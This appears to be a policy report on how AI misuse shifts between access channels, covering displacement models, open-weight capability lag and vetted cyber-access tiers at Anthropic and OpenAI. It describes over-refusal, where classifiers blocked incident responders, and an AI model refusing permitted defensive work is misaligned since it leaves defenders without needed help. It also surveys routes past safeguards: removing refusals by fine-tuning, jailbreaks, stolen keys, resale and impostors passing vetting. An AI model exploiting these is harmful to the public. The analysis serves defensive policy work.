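The same model will be available for longer through Microsoft, which will let customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and use the resulting models until October of that year. A cloud platform can even use a competitor's closure as a selling point. In February, Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) offered existing customers further training of the two models "only on Microsoft Foundry".

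Even so, withholding the strongest models from fine-tuning removes much of what a determined misuser could gain from this channel. Someone who trains away GPT-4.1's refusals still has only a model from April 2025, and a few thousand examples are unlikely to make it as good as a newer model at finding software vulnerabilities. Weakest-channel arbitrage requires nearly the same capability on both channels, and the model available for fine-tuning is much less capable. Withholding newer models helps less against fraud or harassment, where an older model may write well enough.

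Honest customers have several alternatives. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4.1 move to GPT-6 Luna. Those who do so without further training get a model with its refusals intact, which is probably safer. Businesses that still need a specialised model can train an open-weight one. Microsoft offers fine-tuning for Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service. A cloud company that hosts such a model can still filter its answers, but a business that runs the model on its own computers has to supply every runtime safeguard itself.

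None of these companies reports how many customers have taken each path. Accidental loss of refusals should become rarer if most customers move to newer models and don't fine-tune them, but it could become more common, with nobody testing the results, if many train open-weight models on their own computers.

The case for withholding fine-tuning is strong for the most capable models, because there may be no open-weight model with the same dangerous skills. It is much weaker for a model like GPT-4.1, because someone with harmful aims can find a comparable model elsewhere, and a hospital or insurer that switches to its own copy of an open-weight model loses the tests that OpenAI and Microsoft run before release.

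## Does tightening one channel reduce misuse or move it?

Tightening one channel usually reduces some misuse and moves some elsewhere. People who stay on the tightened channel get fewer harmful answers, but people who move to a laxer one may succeed as often as before. The number of successful misuse attempts therefore falls unless nearly everyone moves or the other channel is laxer than the first one used to be. But total harm may hardly fall if the few people who move are the most dangerous.

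### A simple model

Suppose that people make *N* attempts to get a harmful answer from an app, and that in a share *m* of these attempts they move to an API instead. Let *s* be the success rate in the app, *w* the success rate on the API, and *g* the chance that someone who tries to get into the API manages it. Then

successes = *N*[(1 − *m*)*s* + *m* × *g* × *w*].

In an example with invented numbers, people make 1,000 attempts, and 25% succeed on either channel, so there are 250 successes. The developer then cuts the app's success rate to 5%. The table shows how many attempts then succeed, depending on the API's success rate and how many people move to it.

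| API | Nobody moves | A fifth move | 57% move | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, 25% succeed | 50 | 90 | 164 | 250 |
| Open to all, 40% succeed | 50 | 120 | 250 | 400 |
| One mover in ten gets in, 40% of those succeed | 50 | 48 | 44 | 40 |

If the API stays as it was, the developer gains nothing if everyone moves, but successes can't rise above 250, because people who move do no better than they would have done in the old app. But if the developer also loosens the API to 40%, perhaps to please its business customers, the gain disappears once about 57% of people move. If more people move, the two changes together cause more misuse than there was before.

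If only one in ten people who try to move gets in, there is still a gain no matter how many try. Someone who tries to move has a 4% chance of success (10% × 40%), slightly lower than if they stayed in the app. There is a gain at any amount of movement as long as *g* × *w* is below the app's original success rate. With the API at 40%, the developer would need to keep out just over 37.5% of the people who try to move.

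Some people who fail to get into the API will go back to the app. If all 1,000 tried the API first, 40 would succeed there, and 45 of the 900 who didn't get in would succeed in the app. The total would be 85, still far below 250.

The formula counts only attempts that start in the app, but loosening the API's safeguards also helps people who were already misusing the API. If another 200 attempts start on the API, raising their success rate from 25% to 40% adds 30 successes, even if no one moves over from the app.

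Under the cost condition for weakest-channel arbitrage, *m* also rises as the gap between the channels widens. Suppose the trouble of moving is equivalent to losing $10, and 25% of attempts succeed on an API open to all. If 20% succeed on the app, moving improves the chances by only five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only for people who value the answer at more than $200. If 5% succeed on the app, moving improves the chances by 20 points, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values the answer at more than $50. A developer that sees little movement after tightening its app slightly can't assume that it would see as little after tightening it a lot.

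### When a few people do most of the harm

A count of successes can overstate how much harm a safeguard prevents, because it gives a prank the same weight as an attack on a hospital. Suppose ten of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled misusers, who all move to the API, and a tenth of the other 990 attempts move there too. The API is open to everyone, and attempts there still succeed 25% of the time. Total successes fall from 250 to about 72. But if a skilled misuser's success does 1,000 times as much harm as anyone else's, total harm falls by only about 6%, because the skilled misusers succeed as often as before.

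Making the app even stricter, by cutting its success rate from 5% to zero, would remove less than 2% of the original harm. If the API instead turned away half of the skilled people and they gave up, total harm would be about 52% lower than at the start. A developer that judges its safeguards by how many requests they block could easily miss this difference, because ten people barely affect the count.

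The factor of 1,000 should cover only the harm the model adds. Some experts would have broken into the hospital even if the model had refused to help on every channel. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) allow for this by first estimating the risk if the AI assistant weren't available. They then estimate the risk with the assistant and no safeguards, and work out how much the safeguards reduce it.

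For that last step, a developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how many harmful requests they fulfil for the time they spend. It adds time for each account it would have banned, and compares the result with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying.

The same method could cover several channels if the testers were free to choose among them. Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to get a set of harmful answers through the app but only three through the API, including the time to open an account. The 40 hours then deter only people who don't know about the API or can't use it.

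Clymer and colleagues focus on large-scale harm, and they count an effort as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Someone that persistent is unlikely to give up after a few refusals in an app, so for the worst harms it would be sensible to assume *m* is close to 1.

### Does anyone know how many people move?

No published study appears to measure *m* for AI channels. The closest is Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which studied whether people come back to a chatbot after it refuses them. A model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case, to separate the effect of the refusal itself from the kind of person who gets refused. The comparison covered 15 models in two existing collections of conversations. For about half of the models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the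 share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other half showed no clear effect.

These figures don't set an upper or lower limit on *m*. A user who leaves may have given up, switched to another chatbot or stopped for an unrelated reason, and a user who stays may also be trying the same request elsewhere. In one case, people seemed to engage more after a refusal, and Kireyev traced this to persistent users retrying the request. The figures also cover refusals in general, and people with harmful aims may react differently from people whose harmless questions were refused by mistake.

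Criminals' own conversations are better evidence of what misusers do, though they don't provide numbers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines discussions of AI on cybercrime forums. After late 2024, forum users grew frustrated because ways around the big models' safeguards were harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many reported that DeepSeek was less strict than American models, and discussion turned to open-weight models that people could run offline. But the study describes these models as slower, much less useful, and demanding to run. It concludes that safeguards do hinder beginners who want to use AI for cybercrime on a large scale.

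Some criminals looked for alternatives, but the ones they found were worse, and were different models rather than weaker channels for the same one. Similarly, the platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned sent refused requests to a competitor's model. These cases suggest that *m* could be low between one company's channels even when many people leave the company.

A developer could estimate *m* from its own records when it tightens a channel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it adds a stricter malware classifier to its app. Over the next month, people make 600 fewer malware requests there and 90 more on the API. Fraud requests, whose safeguards didn't change, stay level on both channels, so the cause is probably not a general shift of users to the API. About 15% of the missing malware requests therefore seem to have moved to the API. The developer still wouldn't know whether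 the people behind the other 510 gave up or went to another company.

### What happened when other crimes became harder

Criminologists have studied the same problem for decades, asking whether prevention reduces crime or just displaces it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. They concluded that displacement was the exception, and that where it did happen, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

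The opposite effect, in which crime also falls where nobody tried to prevent it, was about as common. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd argue in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that it happens partly because offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, and partly because they come to think crimes are less worthwhile than they are.

The table shows the review's results, as given in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, next to a rough equivalent for AI misuse. Many of the evaluations tested for more than one kind of displacement.

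| What offenders change | Rough equivalent for AI misuse | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Moving to another company's service | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | Turning from malware to fraud | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Picking an easier victim | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | Using another channel for the same crime | 49 | 22% | 12% |
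| Time | Waiting until an open-weight model catches up | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | | 572 | 26% | 27% |

None of these percentages estimates *m*. The 26% is the share of instances in which researchers looked for displacement and found it, not the share of offenders who moved. A change of tactics, which most resembles switching channels, is also among the least studied kinds of displacement, and the 22% figure for it comes from only 11 findings.

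The reasons offenders don't move are more useful than the percentages. The Center explains that they tend to stay with places and methods they know, and that finding new ones takes effort. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one improved its security. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. After a crackdown on street prostitution in London, many of the women left the trade rather than relocating.

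According to the Center, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity than people who act on emotion or on the spur of the moment.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because switching channels is easier than moving to another place. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn its streets, whereas a programmer can open an API account and send the same request. One reseller can also move hundreds of people to another channel. Diffusion of benefits may be weaker too, because a burglar can't easily find out whether the police are watching the next neighbourhood, but someone who suspects that the API is as strict as the app can test it with a request. The frustration on the cybercrime forums looks a little like discouragement spreading, though it may simply reflect better safeguards everywhere.

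The Center also points out that street crime research can miss offenders, who may move to places where researchers have no data or to crimes that are hard to detect. This problem would be worse for AI, because a developer has no data from its competitors and nobody has records of what people do with a model on their own computers.

### Chip cards

Payment cards may be a better guide, because a stolen card number can be used both in shops and online, just as a harmful request can be sent through either an app or an API. Chip cards made shop payments much safer. The chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied card is nearly useless wherever the terminal requires the chip.

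The Atlanta Fed (2019), a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that losses from counterfeit UK cards fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. But losses from lost or stolen UK cards rose nearly 110% from their 2010 level, even though the PIN that came with the chip was meant to prevent this kind of fraud.

Much of the fraud also moved to another channel, online payments. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported in a May 2025 briefing that the rate of fraud in remote payments rose significantly in many countries right after they introduced chip cards. Australia and France later lowered the rate by checking payers' identities more strictly and monitoring transactions in real time.

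The United States switched to chip cards in 2015 and saw no such surge in remote fraud. For debit payments over the networks of Visa, Mastercard and Discover, remote fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the chips could have had much effect. Over the next two years, it rose by less than 2 cents. The Kansas City Fed suggests this was partly because American companies already had better protection for remote payments than companies in other countries had when they switched. It also suggests that fraud in shops was still easy, so fraudsters had little reason to move to remote payments.

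According to an earlier Kansas City Fed briefing, from February 2025, American cards kept their magnetic stripe, which some terminals would still read if the chip failed. On the same networks, the cost of counterfeit fraud fell from 9 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. In Australia and France, it was about a tenth of a cent in 2021.

A low *m* can therefore be a bad sign. When few people leave a channel after a developer tightens it, they may have given up, or the channel may still work for them. It may still work if, for example, an app offers an older, less protected model next to the new one, much as a chip card may still have a magnetic stripe. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would have to measure the success rate *s* in the tightened channel as well as the number of people leaving it.

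Card fraud differs from AI misuse in two ways. Cardholders notice missing money and report it, so banks can add up fraud by channel. The victim of an AI-written scam usually can't tell that a model wrote it, let alone whether the request went through an app or an API. Fraud also costs banks and shops money, so they have a reason to protect the channel criminals move to, whereas an AI company doesn't normally pay for the harm its customers do to others.

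### Protection as strong as the weakest link

The chip card story involved many separate companies, none of which could protect the whole system. Economists have worked out what to expect in that situation. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall that different people build, where an enemy gets in at the lowest point. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the efforts of two builders, the wall's strength depends on min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), the smaller of the two. Builder *i* chooses an effort to maximise

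*P*(min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)) × *v*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub> × *x*<sub>i</sub>,

where *P* is the chance that the wall holds, *v*<sub>i</sub> is what that is worth to the builder, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the cost of each unit of effort. Building higher than your neighbour costs money and makes the city no safer, so neither builder does it. The one with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines the height of the whole wall.

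That is the best they can expect if each decides alone. Varian summarises earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer, which found that the builders might settle on any equal height from zero up to that limit, since each only matches the other.

Suppose a developer would be willing to put ten units of effort into safeguards, a cloud platform six, and a partner with a small budget two. If every misuser finds the partner's product, all three end up putting in two units. Adding partners makes it more likely that at least one has inadequate safeguards. If each of 100 partners independently has a 95% chance of running adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 0.6%.

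In the formula, weakest-link theory sets *m* and *g* to 1, meaning everyone moves and everyone gets in. When most people stay put, the cloud platform's extra four units still protect its own users. The theory also assumes that each channel is protected by a separate party acting in its own interest. But a developer that sells one model through its own app and API controls the safeguards on both. It can also make contracts with the companies that run other channels, as Anthropic does when it attaches rules to its most capable models on other companies' clouds.

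*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes a game that is closer to a choice of channels. The attacker attacks only the least protected player. Each player therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, and in almost all versions of the game the players together spend more on protection than would be best for the group.

Competition between AI companies would strengthen safeguards if the companies behaved like the players in this game, but there is reason to doubt that they do. In the game, the attacked player bears the loss. When a fraudster chooses the AI product with the weakest safeguards, the person who gets the scam message bears the loss, and the company earns a subscription fee. Bad publicity may give the company some reason to avoid being the weakest, but much less than a computer owner has to avoid being hacked.

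### Do open-weight models make the weakest channel irrelevant?

Shutting off a closed model's least protected channel may seem pointless if misusers can download another capable model, remove its refusals and run it without monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this possibility.

How much this matters depends on how good the open-weight models are. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models from early and mid-2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

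The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, roughly matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so none of these results shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

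Neither price nor safeguards would have deterred an attacker from using the open-weight models. A long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests.

The newest closed models are still a few months ahead of open-weight models, and their lead in ability may be larger than one would expect from so short a lag. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will make the same jump. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading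 American models at attacking software.

An attacker with both options will compare them. Let *V*<sub>C</sub> be the value of an answer from the closed model and *V*<sub>O</sub> the value of an answer from an open-weight model that never refuses. The attacker can expect to get the larger of

*g* × *w* × *V*<sub>C</sub> and *V*<sub>O</sub>.

Suppose the closed model's answer is worth 100 to an attacker and the open-weight model's is worth 60. Anyone can get into the closed model's API, where 90% of attempts succeed, so the attacker uses it and can expect a gain of 90. If the developer cuts the API's success rate to 25%, the attacker switches to the open-weight model and gets 60, a third less. Without the open-weight model, the expected gain would fall to 25, a drop of nearly three-quarters. If the open-weight answer were worth 95, the attacker would have been using that model all along, and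 tightening the API would change nothing.

The objection therefore holds only for abilities that open-weight models already have. For newer abilities, tightening the weakest channel gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as a period when people with access to the best closed models can prepare. Four months may be enough to find and repair many flaws in a widely used program, but a hospital with old equipment could need years.

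Outside cybersecurity, the lag is less certain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. But AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so we can't use them to estimate how far open-weight models lag in biology.

Honest users also turn to open-weight models when safeguards block them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the safeguards misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it, so they used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need such models. A developer that tightens one channel can therefore drive away the people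 it meant to protect, while attackers are already using something else.

### Four kinds of harm

**Self-harm.** *m* is probably lowest for people in distress, since they rarely compare channels. Cantor and colleagues got direct answers to 4.6% of very-high-risk questions about suicide in apps and 24.8% through APIs. If 5% of people who would have asked an app used a product with the API's behaviour instead, the overall rate would be 5.6%. Even if 20% did, it would be 8.6%, about a third of the API's rate. A stricter app therefore protects most of its users even if other channels stay lax. It does nothing for someone who started on a lax channel, and it could raise *m* if it offers only a hotline number.

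**Fraud.** Organised fraudsters work for money, can use the same messages anywhere, and may not need the newest model. Their *m* is probably high, and many will have an open-weight model that is good enough, so tightening one company's weakest channel is unlikely to stop an established gang. It can still raise the gang's costs, which matters because this kind of fraud depends on sending huge numbers of cheap messages. A scam that earns $500 a week isn't worth running if replacement accounts cost $600 a week. An amateur with no other tools may stop altogether.

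**Cyberattack.** Beginners and professionals would probably react very differently. The forum study suggests that many beginners struggle once the easy methods stop working, so tightening an app could prevent a large number of minor attacks. Professionals have the skills to use an API or run an open-weight model, and a large ransom justifies the trouble. The example with ten skilled misusers is closest to this case. Keeping the newest abilities off every easily accessible channel until the targeted software is repaired would hold professionals back.

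**Biological weapons.** Very few people attempt this, but one success could outweigh all the other harms together, so the average *m* is almost useless for measuring the risk. The risk depends on whether the most determined person moves to another channel, and someone prepared to spend weeks on a weapon has time to open a few more accounts. A strict app still has some value, because a novice who gets no help may never learn enough to know what to ask elsewhere, and each new account gives a developer another chance to notice. But if the same model provides the help on a cloud platform or in a partner's product, the strict app's main effect on a determined person is to redirect them there.

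## Can a channel have looser safeguards if its users are vetted?

A channel for vetted users can have looser safeguards if few impostors get in and the developer keeps monitoring the people it admits. A classifier often can't distinguish a hired tester's request for help with penetration testing from an intruder's. Vetting users lets the developer treat the two differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a model for this kind of help in one month, and 100 of them are intruders. If the developer answers everyone, it helps all 100 intruders. If it refuses everyone, 9,900 professionals lose a tool they need. Suppose it instead refuses on the public channel and answers on a second channel that is open only to people it has checked. If 8,000 professionals and two intruders pass the check, the developer helps most of the professionals and very few of the intruders, which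 it couldn't do with one setting for everyone.

Vetting keeps most intruders out of the vetted channel, so the developer can refuse less there. In the displacement model, vetting lowers *g*, the chance that a person who tries to switch channels gets in. The developer can also refuse more on the public channel, because professionals can use the vetted one instead.

Splitting the channels can also let a developer release a model to the public sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of Mythos. It released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic reported that new classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, in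 a public contest of more than 1,000 hours. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in the hacking tests, and AISI made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial. Classifiers this strict also block penetration testers, who could not have used the model's hacking skills if Fable had been the only version.

Anthropic had serious reasons to be strict. At the June launch, it warned that such models could help malicious people do serious harm in ways other sources couldn't, and it was particularly concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biological research. In the system card published with the models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Such attackers are also best able to prepare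 a convincing application for vetted access.

### From two versions of Claude to four levels of access

Anthropic first chose the users itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received Mythos Preview in April, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A separate verification programme gave security professionals looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers.

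Since then, Mythos has had more than one level of safeguards. Approved users in every tier can use it, but their tier determines which requests the classifiers block. Counting Fable, the same underlying model now has four levels of cybersecurity safeguards. The table gives the rules for the three vetted tiers in early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission to test their defences.

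| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Testing firms, and companies or governments with their own red team | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| What Anthropic checks | Photo ID; registration details for organisations; the applicant's account of the work | Also evidence of the team's skill or record | Each applicant in depth, together with the US government |
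| What the tier adds | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier still forbids extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and election interference. The biology safeguards also stay on, because scientists apply through a separate programme. In June, Anthropic planned for that programme to lift the biology safeguards and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Separating the two fields limits the damage if the wrong person gets access. For example, someone who steals a penetration tester's account doesn't also get help with dangerous pathogens.

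Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested the tiers. Under each tier's safeguards, Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the classifiers stopped the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the classifiers blocked nothing and 34 attempts (68%) succeeded. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives nearly the same success rate, 67.6%, without any safeguards.

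These figures help explain why Anthropic can check Defense applicants more lightly. Suppose an impostor has a 10% chance of getting Red Team Access. Their chance of completing one of these operations is then 10% × 68%, or 6.8%. With Defense Access, where 8% of attempts succeeded, an impostor would have to pass the check 85% of the time to have the same chance. The comparison is rough, because a classifier may step in only after the model has given useful help. Much also depends on the Red Team check, because on these tasks the classifiers offered no further protection against anyone who passed it.

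Anthropic requires approved users to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, but organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for work on their own systems. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged requests that the programme normally requires, so only exempt organisations can join through Bedrock. For now, the Bedrock customers with the loosest safeguards are therefore ones whose requests the platform doesn't store. AWS has said that its own staff may read flagged Fable requests, so Anthropic may mean a different kind of review.

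The programme has kept growing. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and on November 30 Anthropic opened it to verified US government security teams in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes, and Red adds authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. People who already had access had until October 1 to meet the account requirements. Organisations describe their security work and provide information for verification, and OpenAI requires stronger verification and access controls for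 Red.

Users generally need a higher level of approval for newer or more specialised models. The table shows OpenAI's rules at the end of November.

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
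| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

Access to Astra has widened since its launch. In September, only a small group of testers could use its full cybersecurity capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. As late as November 21, only Red customers got fewer refusals from Astra. By November 30, OpenAI had extended this to Blue users in organisations that also have Red approval.

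The two Cyber models differ from Mythos in how their safeguards were loosened. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber itself to refuse fewer risky requests. Anthropic can make Mythos stricter by switching classifiers back on, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. OpenAI could put stricter classifiers around GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they wouldn't restore the refusals that training removed, so keeping this model off public channels matters more.

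Approved users get standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on. These steps prevent a company from loosening the safeguards for its whole staff by accident. Some blocks remain even with Red approval, and OpenAI's ban on unauthorised attacks still applies.

Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. Organisations with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only if they set up Private Safety Processing, the system OpenAI previewed in August for finding patterns across requests without reading them. They must also send requests from approved network addresses. OpenAI's guidance for applicants doesn't explain how long the company keeps other Daybreak requests or who reads them.

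Blue may also allow more than its description suggests. In August, OpenAI tested whether models could turn a flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue's safeguards performed best within the standard limit on attempt length. OpenAI doesn't list writing exploits among Blue's uses, so the usage rules and monitoring may do more than refusals to keep Blue users to defensive work. Anthropic's Defense tier blocked most attempts in Anthropic's own test, but the two tests are too different to compare the tiers directly.

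### What refusing too much costs

Strict safeguards can block legitimate security work. In July 2026, Claude blocked Hugging Face's staff from using it to analyse the break-in, so they turned to open-weight models. Analysing an attack with a model means giving it the attacker's code and commands, so a classifier can easily mistake the work for an attack. The responders could still investigate, but they lost the help of stronger models when they had the least time to find a replacement.

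Their experience was not unusual. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue now cover incident response. But Anthropic's two-day target for Defense applications is a long wait during an attack, so an organisation has to apply before it needs the access. Companies with a security team may think to do that, but a company that has never been attacked is less likely to, and may get its first refusal during an attack.

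Vetted access also appears to speed up ordinary security work. Project Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are of critical or high severity. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, reports that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

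These figures don't show how much of the benefit came from the looser safeguards, because the partners also had a more capable model and, in many cases, free credits to run it. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But partners that found a lot may have been more willing to answer, so extrapolating from their results could exaggerate the total.

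### Ways that vetting can fail

An applicant can lie about who they are, so Anthropic asks individuals for an original identity document and may ask for a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access can cite an accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has neither must show a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks would stop most criminals, but a state agency may be able to pass them by running a real company for a year.

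Impostors have already obtained ordinary Claude accounts this way, as with MiniMax's alleged shell company and the new identities behind the platform for life scientists. Neither case involved the stricter checks for vetted access. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which is fair to an honest firm that forgot a document but also gives an impostor more chances to get through, unless Anthropic compares each application with earlier ones.

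A dishonest insider at an approved firm can misuse its access without lying to the developer. A tester with permission to attack a client's network could also attack a hospital's without permission, and the requests may look identical. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections, and it allows only the team named in the application to use the access. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. For example, if an organisation goes over its user limit in the developer console, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards. But for background checks, Anthropic accepts the organisation's own declaration.

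The employer can catch this tester more easily than Anthropic can, because it knows which systems the team has permission to attack that week. The customer alerts planned under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could therefore help, unless the attacker runs the firm. Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos up to August 2026, which is encouraging, but it had chosen the users itself until then. The October expansion opened the model to many more people, and an insider's misuse is particularly hard to tell from normal work.

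Someone can also steal an honest user's account. The thief then has the owner's approval, so the identity check doesn't protect against this. The countermeasures are mostly technical. Defense Access requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and Red Team Access requires them to switch keys off in Anthropic's console. From December 15, Defense Access users must also give up long-lived keys and use a sign-in method that resists fake login pages. OpenAI's security keys for individuals serve the same purpose.

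The stolen-key cases suggest that these rules would help. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen Claude key for about three weeks. If the owner had replaced the key every seven days, it would have stopped working within a week, and the thieves would have had to steal another. Short-lived keys help less if malware stays on the owner's computer, because it can copy each new key or use a session that is already open. Only Specialized Access explicitly requires malware protection on every device.

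If an approved customer resells access, hundreds of people whom nobody has vetted can use the model. OpenAI's contract limits use to the customer's own staff and approved purposes, and OpenAI uses a separate partner programme to review companies that want to build products for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm sells. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the work, and the client receives only the finished result. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts to the model with the looser safeguards.

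People resell ordinary accounts despite bans on resale, so a ban alone isn't enough. Vetted access should sell for more than a discounted normal subscription because it has looser safeguards. A limit of 75 users makes large-scale resale harder, but a reseller can pass many customers' requests through one user's account. The developer would then have to notice that one tester's account was in use around the clock, apparently for unrelated clients.

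A user's purpose can change after approval, even if the application was honest. A firm that tested its clients' defences may get a new owner who wants to sell exploits to a government, or an employee may move from the security team to a product team and keep their access. Both developers allow for this by tying approval to a particular organisation and use, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but the developer still has to notice the change. Neither company's guidance for applicants mentions regular renewal, which would at least require the new owner to describe the firm's work again.

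The poxvirus grant application is the closest documented example, though it came through a reseller and not a vetting programme. A developer that approves such a project approves its stated aim, which in that case was to weaken the virus. The developer can't tell from the requests alone whether the aim has changed.

### Who gets left out

The people with the strongest claim to a defensive tool are often the least able to prove that claim. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on may have neither the certified security programme nor the named red team that a large bank has.

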